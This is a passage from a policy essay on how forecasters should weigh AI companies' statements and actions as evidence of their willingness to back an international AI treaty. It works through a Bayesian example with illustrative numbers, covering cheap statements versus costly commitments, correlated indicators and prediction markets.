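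Both the attack and the faster research came in time for the September essays. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios). Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that "internal results" led him to strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Outsiders could read this figure but not check it.

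OpenAI's website also happens to show Lehane's position before and after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 15 July he was warning states against "mission creep" and promoting a US-led framework for standards. By 9 September he wanted international agreement on when development should slow or stop, and thought "everything should be on the table". So much else happened in those eight weeks, including the release of GPT-6 Astra, that the comparison can't isolate the attack's effect.

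The shift also looks smaller on the four-level scale than in the headlines. Anthropic had reached level 3 in June, five weeks before the public heard of the attack, and was still there in September. OpenAI moved from level 2 to just short of level 3. Pachocki wanted mandatory safety bars, but he left open whether auditors, governments or "international bodies" would enforce them. The summer's events changed what the firms wanted to coordinate more than how strict a commitment they would accept.

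### Cheap statements and costly acts

Bayes' rule is the standard way to decide how much a new piece of evidence should change a forecast. In odds form it reads:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence hardly matters.

In this example, a forecaster starts with a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) that a firm would still support a treaty with inspections once governments were ready to sign it. All the numbers here and below are invented.

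| What the firm does | Chance if it would support the treaty | Chance if it would not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it favors international cooperation | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Admits embedded evaluators voluntarily | 50% | 25% | 2 | 18% |
| Endorses a specific treaty text with inspections | 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% |

The starting odds are 1 to 9, or 10%. The statement raises them to 1.5 to 9, or 14%, while the endorsement raises them to 20 to 9, or 69%.

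The first ratio is low because firms say such things whether or not they mean them. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders described an authority with powers of inspection, but two years later the company was asking for a voluntary partnership. People can also sign a statement despite having serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July statement because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, although he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

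A statement commits a firm to even less when it comes with conditions. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown "would require multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't require Anthropic to do anything while nobody is offering those terms.

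Endorsing a specific text is different because the firm can no longer decide for itself what its support means. Governments could cite the text's inspection clause to the firm, and investors could estimate how the limits would affect its growth. At least one detailed proposal already exists, from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, with verification as a central part. No frontier firm is known to have endorsed it.

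A firm that was certain no government would adopt the text could also endorse it just for the publicity. If 5% of unwilling firms would do that instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 4 and the new probability from 69% to 31%. An endorsement should therefore count for more once governments have begun to negotiate.

A firm that accepts embedded evaluators and delays training gives up time and some secrecy, which is good evidence that it takes safety seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the firm would sign a treaty, because a firm hoping to avoid one by regulating itself might do exactly the same things.

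For now, a firm's silence is only weak evidence that it is unwilling. Using the numbers in the table, 80% of willing firms would not endorse a text, so a forecaster who sees no endorsement should lower the probability that the firm is willing only from 10% to about 8%. The drop should be much larger if the firm declined to answer a direct question from a government.

### Indicators with a common cause

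A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something the others don't. In September, Lehane wrote that Astra's capabilities, early evidence of faster research and Pachocki's essay "all point in the same direction". We should expect them to agree, since Pachocki was writing about the same models and much the same research.

If a forecaster treats Pachocki's essay, Lehane's essay and Altman's favorable reply to Amodei as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they multiply the odds by about 3.4 and raise the probability from 10% to 27%. But if all three reflect one decision inside OpenAI, the second and third add almost nothing, and the probability should rise only to about 14%.

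Indicators of different triggers can share a cause too. One bad accident could lead to lawsuits, new exclusions in insurance policies and a dozen bills within a few months. Indicators in three rows of the lead-time table, including the accident's own row, would change at once, and a forecaster who gave each row full weight would count the accident three times.

The remedy is to ask how likely the new evidence was, given what has already happened. After an accident that killed hundreds of people, legislators would almost certainly propose a bill. If the chance of a bill is 95% when the firm would support a treaty and 90% when it would not, the bill's likelihood ratio is only 1.06. A bill drafted before an accident becomes public, as the AI Kill Switch Act was, deserves more weight because it suggests that legislators were already worried.

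### Published forecasts

A news search found no published forecast or prediction-market question on whether an AI company will support a treaty, though forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold may host one. The closest was a Polymarket market, where traders on 10 October gave Anthropic a 40% chance of pausing AI training by the end of that month (24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026)). Anthropic announced its pretraining delay on 30 November, a month after that deadline.

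Even an accurate forecast of a pause would be weak evidence about a treaty, since a company can pause on its own. A better question would name the companies, the act and a deadline, such as whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will, by the end of 2027, publicly endorse a published treaty text that lets foreign inspectors into its own data centers. If employees who had seen internal results traded on them, the market price might also show signs of research acceleration before the firms disclosed it, although their employers would have good reason to forbid such trading.
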